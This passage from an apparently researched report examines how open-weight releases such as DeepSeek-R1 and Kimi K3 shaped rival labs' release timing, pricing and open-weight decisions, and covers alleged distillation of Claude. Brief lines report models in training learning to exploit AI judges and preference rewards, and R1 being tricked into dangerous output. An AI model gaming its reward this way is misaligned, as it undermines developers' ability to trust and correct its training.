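The two models were also closer on some tests than on others. The table gives the developers' own scores on AIME (a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and Codeforces (programming contests). The percentages are for a single attempt at each question.

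| Model | Public release | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% | 73.3% | 1,258 |
| o1 (scores from September 2024) | December 2024 | 74.4% | 77.3% | 1,673 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 31 January 2025 | 83.6% | 77.0% | 2,073 |

R1 was far ahead of o1-preview in mathematics and programming, but slightly behind it in science. The original abstract of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that the model's performance on reasoning tasks is comparable to that of o1-1217, OpenAI's version of 17 December. If o1-1217 is the right comparison, the catch-up lag was only 34 days, but the release delay was about thirteen months because customers had to wait until December for the full o1, so the total is still about fourteen months.

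OpenAI had already presented o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. According to Willison, who took notes during the broadcast, OpenAI's chart showed o3 at 96.7% on AIME and o1 at 83.3%. So even if R1 fully matched o1, it did not match the best model OpenAI was testing.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek published R1's weights with a paper on how it had trained the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's central experiment produced a model called R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained but had not yet learned to follow instructions. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples next, but Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find.

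DeepSeek's researchers gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic with answers that a computer could check. The model had to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. It was rewarded for correct answers and for keeping to this format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. The researchers avoided using a second AI model to judge the reasoning because they had found that the model in training learned to exploit such judges.

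The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares 16 answers that the model writes to the same question. It gives each answer an advantage, A = (r − mean)/std, where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, 4 are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once.

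An older algorithm, PPO, does this with a second model that predicts the expected reward. That model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so replacing it with a group average saves a lot of memory and computation.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only if the starting model sometimes solves the problem. DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems at the start of training, which was enough for the method to work. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

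After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. During training, without being taught to, the model also wrote longer responses, checked its work and tried other approaches more often, and at one point suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language, and next trained the model on selected answers, including answers to writing and other general tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 steps, because the model began to exploit them with longer training.

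Most of these extra stages improved R1 as an assistant rather than as a problem solver. From R1-Zero to R1, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval, which estimates how much people would like a model's answers, but by only two points on AIME. An outside laboratory that mainly wanted the mathematical ability could therefore have got most of it from the simplest part of the training process.

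DeepSeek called the release "fully open-source" but did not publish the training data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, from September 2025, reports that a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper gave the model's training cost for the first time, the equivalent of $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model. Adding reasoning was therefore cheap for a developer that already had a good base model.

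### Why the method spread further than the weights

DeepSeek (2025) released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them, and explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, so DeepSeek also used its outputs to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It claimed that the two largest were on par with o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model.

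A small model trained this way depends on R1 as its teacher and usually remains weaker than R1. A lab that has the method can apply it to its own base model, with its own problems and more computing power, and may produce a better model than R1. It can also try the method in fields where R1 is weak, as long as it can check the answers automatically.

Researchers took up R1's methods. The model had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025, more than any other open-weight model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models that year might have drawn on R1 in some way. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, described efforts to improve existing models with R1's methods and to apply those methods beyond mathematics and programming.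 He also said that replications by other laboratories were evidence that the methods probably work without copying OpenAI's outputs, which DeepSeek denies having done.

These are experts' impressions, and it is hard to tell how much of the later progress depended on the paper. Cloutier and colleagues write that every major laboratory was already publishing research on longer thinking by mid-2024. OpenAI had also announced that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked. DeepSeek showed that a simple version was enough, which probably saved other developers months of trial and error.

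The paper probably helped others catch up more than it helped OpenAI move ahead, since OpenAI already had o1 and o3.

### What OpenAI had already planned

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called it an impressive model and wrote that "we will pull up some releases" (quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*). This is unusually direct evidence, because the person in charge of the release schedule linked a change in it to a new competitor. But Altman did not name the releases, and Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reports that he wrote in the same post that the company was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap.

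OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller version of o3, four days later. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) presented the launch against the background of R1, and it is easy to read it as the first of the promised early releases. The earlier announcements rule that out:

- On 20 December 2024, Altman said that OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after, according to Quartz.
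- On 17 January, three days before R1, he wrote that OpenAI had a final version of o3-mini and would ship it in about "a couple of weeks". Windows Central's *OpenAI will launch o3 mini in a couple of weeks* (2025) reproduces the post.
- On 31 January, exactly two weeks after that post, OpenAI released o3-mini.

OpenAI had planned to launch the full o3 soon after o3-mini, but did not release it as a separate model until April, nearly four months after presenting it in December. The release delay for OpenAI's best reasoning model was therefore at least that long, even with R1 freely available. OpenAI may have brought other products forward, but R1 evidently did not create enough pressure to keep o3 on its original schedule.

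Whether R1 led OpenAI to offer free access to a reasoning model is harder to judge. On 23 January, three days after R1's release, Altman announced that users of the free version of ChatGPT would get o3-mini (TechRadar, *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all*, 2025). It would be their first reasoning model in ChatGPT. OpenAI also tripled the daily message limit for Plus and Team subscribers, from 50 with o1-mini to 150 with o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025). DeepSeek was offering R1 on its own website, so a competitive response would make sense.

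However, OpenAI had said when it launched o1-preview that it planned to give free users access to o1-mini. Altman's announcement also came before the weekend when DeepSeek's app became the top free app in Apple's App Store. R1 may still have hurried the decision or made the offer more generous.

The evidence that R1 influenced OpenAI is stronger for visible reasoning. R1 showed users its full chain of thought. According to the developer Manton Reece (2025), OpenAI's staff discussed showing more of their models' thinking, as R1 did, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January. A week later, OpenAI began showing a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text.

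OpenAI had shown summaries of its models' reasoning since September, so Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* overstates the change when it describes o3-mini's display of its thinking as an imitation of DeepSeek. But o3-mini did show more detail, and R1 gave OpenAI a specific reason to reconsider hiding the reasoning. OpenAI had hidden it partly to stop competitors from learning from it, and had less to protect once anyone could generate similar reasoning with R1 and legally train on it.

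### Google and other closed rivals

Some of OpenAI's decisions can be explained without reference to open-weight models. Google already had a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, when OpenAI presented o3. Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025), published before R1 came out, treated OpenAI's tests of o3 and o3-mini as a sign of growing competition with rivals such as Google.

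DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had also shown reasoning models by 20 December, including an early preview of R1. So open-weight developers may have added to the pressure behind OpenAI's January date, though the release of R1 did not. The available statements don't separate their influence from Google's.

Google may also have influenced the eventual release of o3. Cloutier and colleagues describe OpenAI and Google as trading the lead on reasoning benchmarks in 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as o3's main rival. Anthropic is less likely to have influenced the release, because in their account it never competed for the top of those benchmarks and focused on making Claude a coding agent.

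During the Reddit session, Altman said that OpenAI would produce better models but "maintain less of a lead" than in previous years. Because this was an awkward concession, it is more credible as a description of how he saw the competition, but it doesn't show that OpenAI released its best models sooner as a result.

### From the Reddit session to gpt-oss

At the same session, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. He said that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025). Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the remark to the shock over DeepSeek.

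OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b about six months later, in August 2025. It said open models would help people who wanted to run and adapt a model on their own systems, and smaller organisations that could not afford closed ones. Altman also spoke of giving the world an open set of AI tools built in the United States on democratic values. This implied a comparison with China, whose developers by then made many of the strongest open models.

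Competition from closed models is a weaker explanation for the release of gpt-oss, since a better product from Google or Anthropic gives OpenAI little reason to give weights away. A strong open model had not been enough on its own either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came close to GPT-4o in July 2024, and OpenAI did not respond by releasing open weights. R1 therefore probably contributed to the release, although other Chinese models released in the following months may have mattered as much. The discussions Altman mentioned in January may also have begun before R1.

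R1 and its successors also made gpt-oss easier to justify. OpenAI's marginal-risk argument relied partly on comparing it with existing open models, and each strong open model released since January had raised that baseline.

In DeepSeek's paper, Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that releasing R1 carries risks, since users can trick it into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and further training can remove its protections. They rate its built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

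### R1's standing since then

R1 held up reasonably well during its first year. In September 2025, Sun told Scientific American that R1 was still very competitive for research. In her group's tests on scientific tasks such as analysing and visualising data, R1 offered one of the best balances of ability and cost, though it was not the most accurate model.

In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues claimed that no one had used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike newer open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. This is probably an exaggeration, since R1 was downloaded millions of times, but its limitations make the general point plausible. Guo and colleagues write that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. They had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better at it than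 DeepSeek's previous model. Coding agents, which became the main commercial use of the strongest models, depend on both tool use and software engineering.

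## Kimi K3: price competition from open weights in 2026

DeepSeek-R1 mainly helped other developers, who could copy its training method, while Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had more effect on customers. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 at 30% of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two weeks later, OpenAI cut the prices of its two cheaper GPT-5.6 models.

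The gap to the internal frontier narrows only if a laboratory releases a better model sooner than it otherwise would have, so price cuts alone are not enough.

### Launch and test results

K3 was a closed model for its first eleven days. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot first offered it through its own apps and its API, which lets other companies' software use the model, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It published them that day. Moonshot did the same with an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which went on sale on 23 October and became downloadable on 4 November.

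Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July, the fourth-best result in the world. Moonshot AI's documentation for the model, *Kimi K3*, compares it with closed models on more than forty benchmarks, with mixed results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, K3 scored 43.5% without tools, close to Sol's 44.5% but well below Fable 5's 53.3%. On FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software engineering, it scored 81.2, between Fable 5's 86.6 and Sol's 71.3.

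Fable's safeguards may explain some of K3's wins. K3 scored 42 and Fable 35 on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, but Fable's safeguards sent work to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks. Anthropic says this happens in at most 5% of sessions in ordinary use. The comparison is still the right one for customers, who can't buy Fable without its safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of how close Moonshot was to Anthropic's best model.

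K3.1 Pro came closer to the leaders, at least in Moonshot's own tests. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer terminal, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from training to limit misuse. The released model solved 81% of a set of hard security problems, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, so a developer can publish a model's weights and still hold back some capability.

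### Downloading K3 and running it

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 104 billion of them for each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes). This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 specialised AI chips.

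Few organisations own such a system, and fewer could keep it busy. Suppose the hardware costs $200 an hour and produces 20 million tokens an hour at full load, which works out to $10 per million tokens. A company that needs only two million tokens an hour would pay $100 per million, because the hardware costs the same when mostly idle. Most users of K3 therefore need a hosting company, which can fill the machines with requests from many customers.

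Competition between hosts should push the price in this example towards $10, but K3's licence weakens it. The licence for its predecessor, K2, only required very large commercial products to display the model's name prominently. The K3 licence, quoted in Willison (2026), adds that a company selling access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million in a year.

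The blog Interconnected points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold, and predicts that Moonshot will take a share of the revenue. If that share were $3 per million tokens in the example, no host could charge less than $13 for long. Companies that run K3 only for their own use still pay Moonshot nothing.

When the weights came out, seven hosts were already offering K3 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. This is consistent with the licence holding prices up, but hosts had also had little time to undercut one another. In October, Moonshot itself offered a lower price, charging $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro, according to Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026).

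Even with the licence, the extra hosts were useful because Moonshot did not have enough chips. TechNode (2026) reports that requests in the first 48 hours nearly filled Moonshot's computing cluster, so the company stopped selling new consumer subscriptions to protect service for existing subscribers. The customers it turned away could not get K3 elsewhere until the weights were released and other companies could host it.

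### How much people use open models

Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. DeepSeek also overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter counts only its own traffic, which leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run open weights on their own machines. Its users also probably care more about price than most, since much of what it offers is an easy way to switch between models.

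Hosting companies also report large volumes. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that one of them, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The two figures are almost five months apart in a fast-growing market, and a token from a cheap model counts as much as one from an expensive one.

Mozilla's survey of developers suggests that many try open models but fewer rely on them. Of those surveyed, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to be used in a finished product. The most common complaint was the cost of computing, at 27%, while 17% said the models were not good enough.

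Moonshot's revenue is better evidence that people will pay for an open-weight model. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), citing a Chinese news outlet, puts annualised revenue above $100 million in early March. *Moonshot AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts it at $200 million in April, $300 million in June and $1 billion later in 2026. It adds that over 70% of new users after K3's launch came from outside China. The revenue figures come from outsiders rather than audited accounts, and revenue had already tripled in the months before K3.

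Final customers don't see some of this use. Fortune (2026) reports that the programming company Cursor used an earlier Kimi model to help build its own coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash used Kimi K2.6 for its simpler work. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own model, Inkling. Download counts would miss most of this use. They are also a poor measure of how much a model as large as K3 is used, because a host can download the weights once and serve thousands of customers.

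### What the closed laboratories did

Fortune, Chang (2026) in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, and CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* give the July prices of the main competing models.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 |
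| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | $15, then $12 from 30 July |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | $6, then $1.20 from 30 July |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open | $0.87 |

On 14 July, two days before K3's launch, Sam Altman wrote that Sol was already half the price of Fable 5 and that OpenAI would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter of the price". He was comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, a closed rival, although Chang also mentions cheap Chinese models as a source of pressure.

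OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 prices on 30 July, three days after Moonshot published K3's weights and three weeks after GPT-5.6 launched. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that price cuts often come months after a launch. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says the company was passing on savings from running its models more efficiently. It had used Sol to find calculations that its systems could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. Axios and CNA add that Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI, but they present this as background and don't attribute it to the company.

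Greater efficiency explains how OpenAI could afford the cuts, but not why they were so uneven. Luna's output price fell by 80%, from above GLM-5.2's to close to DeepSeek V4's. Terra's price fell from the same as K3's to below it. Sol became faster at the same standard price, and *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says Sol's quicker version became more expensive. OpenAI cut prices most where open models were cheapest, which is some evidence that those models influenced the decision.

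K3 itself is a less convincing cause. Sol was the OpenAI model closest to K3 in capability and cost twice as much, so a response aimed at K3 should have included Sol. Competition from closed models could also explain Luna's price cut. Google had released two cheap models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a little over a week earlier. Anthropic did not cut its prices in July, but it replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with a more capable model at the same price. Open models in general probably made OpenAI's cuts larger or quicker, but it is hard to say by how much.

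The July price cuts greatly benefited customers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI says that Luna performs as well as the leading models of a year earlier, and that a task that cost a dollar on those models costs about six cents on Luna. But the public had already had that level of capability for a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had launched Sol and Fable 5 before K3 came out, and the price cuts did not make any model better than those available.

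### Open weights from Meta and Amazon

NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances* reports that Sam Altman admitted Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K2 influenced OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in 2025. After K3's launch, Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quoted a researcher, Landay, who expected competition from Chinese developers and smaller American laboratories to push the leading companies to release more capable open models. Two large American companies had done so by December.

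Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. The Indian Express describes the release as an attempt to regain lost ground in open-weight AI and notes that Muse Spark had been proprietary since its debut in April, about six months earlier. According to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), Meta built the downloadable model from Muse Spark 1.2, a later version than the April release, and gave it extra safety training because users can run it without the controls in Meta's own services. Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remained closed.

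Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. It can run on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktops, which Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* says can have 512 gigabytes of memory each. K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would not fit on them. Several competing hosts, including Fireworks, Groq and Together AI, also offered Muse Spark Open. It scored below K3 and two other Chinese open models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so it mainly affected who could run a fairly strong model and where.

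Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that it scored 65.4 on Amazon's own software engineering test, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro but behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that the smallest version needs at least four Nvidia GB300 chips. That is far more hardware than a desktop computer has, but far fewer chips than the 64 recommended for K3.

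Ergo costs $3 per million output tokens on Amazon's cloud, less than a third of K3.1 Pro's price, but the average programming task in Amazon's tests cost only 11% less with Ergo ($1.41 versus $1.58). Models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, so the price per token alone doesn't determine what customers pay.

K3 probably did not cause Amazon to start building Ergo. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* says the company built it in about six months, which would put the start around June, before K3's launch. Later competition may still have influenced Amazon's decision to publish the weights. Amazon also has a commercial reason to publish them, because it earns money from customers who run Ergo on its cloud. Neither company's release gave the public a better model than the leading closed ones, so both are weak evidence that open competition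 brings new capabilities to the public earlier.

### Whether cheap models cut the money for research

Competition from open models could turn AI into a commodity, which buyers choose mainly on price because one supplier's version is as good as another's. A laboratory might then never earn back the cost of training a leading model, and investors might not fund the next one.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that Dean Ball, who supports open models but now works at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist" after K3's release. His remarks drew an angry reaction online. The article warns that many prominent voices in the debate have an incentive to play down the best open models. In Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, Ball suggests that Chinese companies publish weights because they know very few people would pay for Chinese models that are behind the frontier.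 Moonshot's growing revenue counts against that explanation, though free weights may have helped it find its paying customers.

In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose openly releasing a small model about as capable as GPT-3 before Stability AI or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage similar releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, which Willison (2026) quotes, became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit. It is strong evidence that Altman believed free models could reduce investment in rivals, because he wrote it privately at the time. But he was talking about new companies, which have less money and fewer customers to fall back on than OpenAI or Anthropic.

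K3 alarmed investors. Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* links it to a fall in American chip stocks, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that it led investors to reconsider how profitable frontier models would be. But share prices reflect expectations, and the revenue reported so far does not show the damage investors feared. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, nearly all of it added since May 2025. Strong open models were available throughout that period.

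Moonshot's revenue of $1 billion is less than 2% of Anthropic's, but a closed laboratory could lose more than Moonshot earns, because K3 is cheaper. Output tokens that cost $50 from Fable cost $15 from K3. If all of Moonshot's revenue came from customers who had switched from Fable, Anthropic would have lost about $3.3 billion, or 5% of its revenue. The loss could be smaller, since many of those customers would never have paid for Fable, or larger, since other hosts and other open models also take sales.

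This evidence is too early to settle the argument. K3's weights had been available for less than four weeks when Cloutier and colleagues published their figure. Anthropic's revenue might also have grown faster without open competitors. Research budgets depend on the money left after paying for computing, which can shrink while revenue grows.

OpenAI argues that cheaper models attract more use, and that the extra revenue funds research on the next generation. Just to maintain its revenue, OpenAI must sell five times as many Luna tokens after that model's 80% price cut, and 25% more Terra tokens after a 20% cut. CNA reports analysts' concern that the cuts could strain the company's finances even if they increase use. OpenAI limited that risk by leaving Sol's price unchanged.

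## Distillation and chip access: how open-weight developers catch up

Moonshot and the other Chinese open-weight developers have much less computing power than the American laboratories they compete with. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. One way to compensate is to train on the answers of the American laboratories' models. This works only with models the Chinese developers can use, so they can't train on the answers of a model that a laboratory withholds.

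### Learning from a stronger model

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from all of a teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher gives three candidate words 70%, 20% and 10%, the student learns that the second is twice as likely as the third. The teacher's answer shows only the word it picked, so a developer with just the text needs more examples to teach the student the same thing. Epoch AI notes that training on text alone isn't strictly distillation, though people often call it that.

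A stronger model's text output alone can save a developer a lot of work. In the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. A stronger model can supply a worked solution, and the weaker model learns from every step instead of from a single reward at the end. The weaker model's developer also avoids paying for the failed attempts that went into training the stronger one.

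Closed models can also help open-weight developers with reinforcement learning, which needs practice problems and a reliable way to grade answers. A strong model can supply both. This weakens Lambert's argument that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, because developers who copy fewer answers from closed models may still depend on them for problems and grading.

Distillation is often legitimate. Laboratories distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone train on its outputs. The dispute is about developers that train on the outputs of a competitor's closed model against its terms. When a laboratory starts selling a more capable model, its competitors also get better outputs to train on.

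### The allegations of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies had also broken its terms of service.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What they targeted |
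|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution, based on technical records of the requests and, in some cases, on what other companies had seen. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model being trained. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is accurate, MiniMax began collecting training data from a new closed model almost as soon as it was released.

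None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that Kimi K3's improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Neither that denial, which concerns a later model, nor DeepSeek's denial that it copied OpenAI's outputs for R1 addresses the traffic that Anthropic described in February.

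The numbers come from Anthropic's own records, and the company had a policy interest in publishing them. A Fudan University memo (2026) points out that Anthropic also used the announcement to argue for American controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

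There is some outside evidence for the practice, though not for Anthropic's figures. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models train on the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems. Researchers have also compared the words that different models overuse. Epoch AI says the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, but is unsure how much weight to give them. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

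Anthropic later alleged distillation on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026) reports 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Better detection may account for some of the increase. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, so at least one trailing developer had access to Anthropic's strongest generation of models.

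### How much distillation explains

Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, estimates that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that rate, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve a model noticeably in post-training. By comparison, Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models.

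At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, about 1% of the total. That is not far below the amount needed to train R1's student models, but those models were much smaller than DeepSeek's main models, and some of the exchanges were requests for Claude to grade answers. The allegations are therefore better evidence that MiniMax relied heavily on Claude than that DeepSeek did.

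To gauge how much computing developers saved, which the number of tokens doesn't show, Epoch AI looked at Alibaba's Qwen models after DeepSeek distilled R1 into them. On GPQA, a science test, the distilled models matched ordinary models pretrained with several times more computation. On a mathematics test, they matched models pretrained with orders of magnitude more. The large difference suggests that distilling some narrow skills takes much less computation than distilling general ability.

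There is less evidence on how distillation affects general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on how much distillation reduced the tokens needed in that case. Epoch's overall guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing by "several times" but does not close it.

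Distillation is limited partly because small students can't learn everything their teacher can do. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other work, which would help explain why open models trail by more on private tests. Epoch AI agrees with Lambert that reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which followers still have to do themselves.

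Distillation also makes followers' methods look closer to the leaders' than they are. Buck argues that leading companies have few technical secrets, citing the small gap between open and closed models. But he adds in a footnote that open developers probably distilled a lot, so the gap in capability understates how far behind their algorithms are. Suppose an open model trails by five months, but would have trailed by nine if its developer had used only its own methods and data. Benchmarks would show the five-month gap, and the other four months would become visible only if the developer could no longer train on stronger models' answers.

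### Papers, staff and cheaper training

Followers also learn from published research, as they did from DeepSeek's R1 paper, and sometimes they need very little information. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the broad design came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, scoring 80.3% on one measure against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Knowing that something works can be enough to make others put effort into it, and this would also be true of a model that a laboratory announced but never sold.

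Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, but hiring probably helps the leading developers at least as much as those trying to catch up. Some researchers leave large laboratories for smaller ones, as when OpenAI staff joined the French company Mistral, and many go the other way. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

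Epoch AI is sceptical that copied ideas can offset a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy other developers' results.

Epoch asks whether each source of progress helps poorer developers more than richer ones. That is the right test of whether followers can overtake the leaders, but followers can stay a fixed time behind even if progress helps everyone equally. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of k every year for all developers, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can reach the leader's present level after log 10/log k years.

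Estimates of k vary widely. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, suggests k could be as high as 60. One commenter finds 16 to 26 reasonable, perhaps slightly high, for the falling cost of reaching a benchmark score. For catch-up progress in methods, the commenter thinks that range is too high and 3 is too low. The wait is 25 months if k is 3, ten months if it is 16, and eight and a half months if it is 26.
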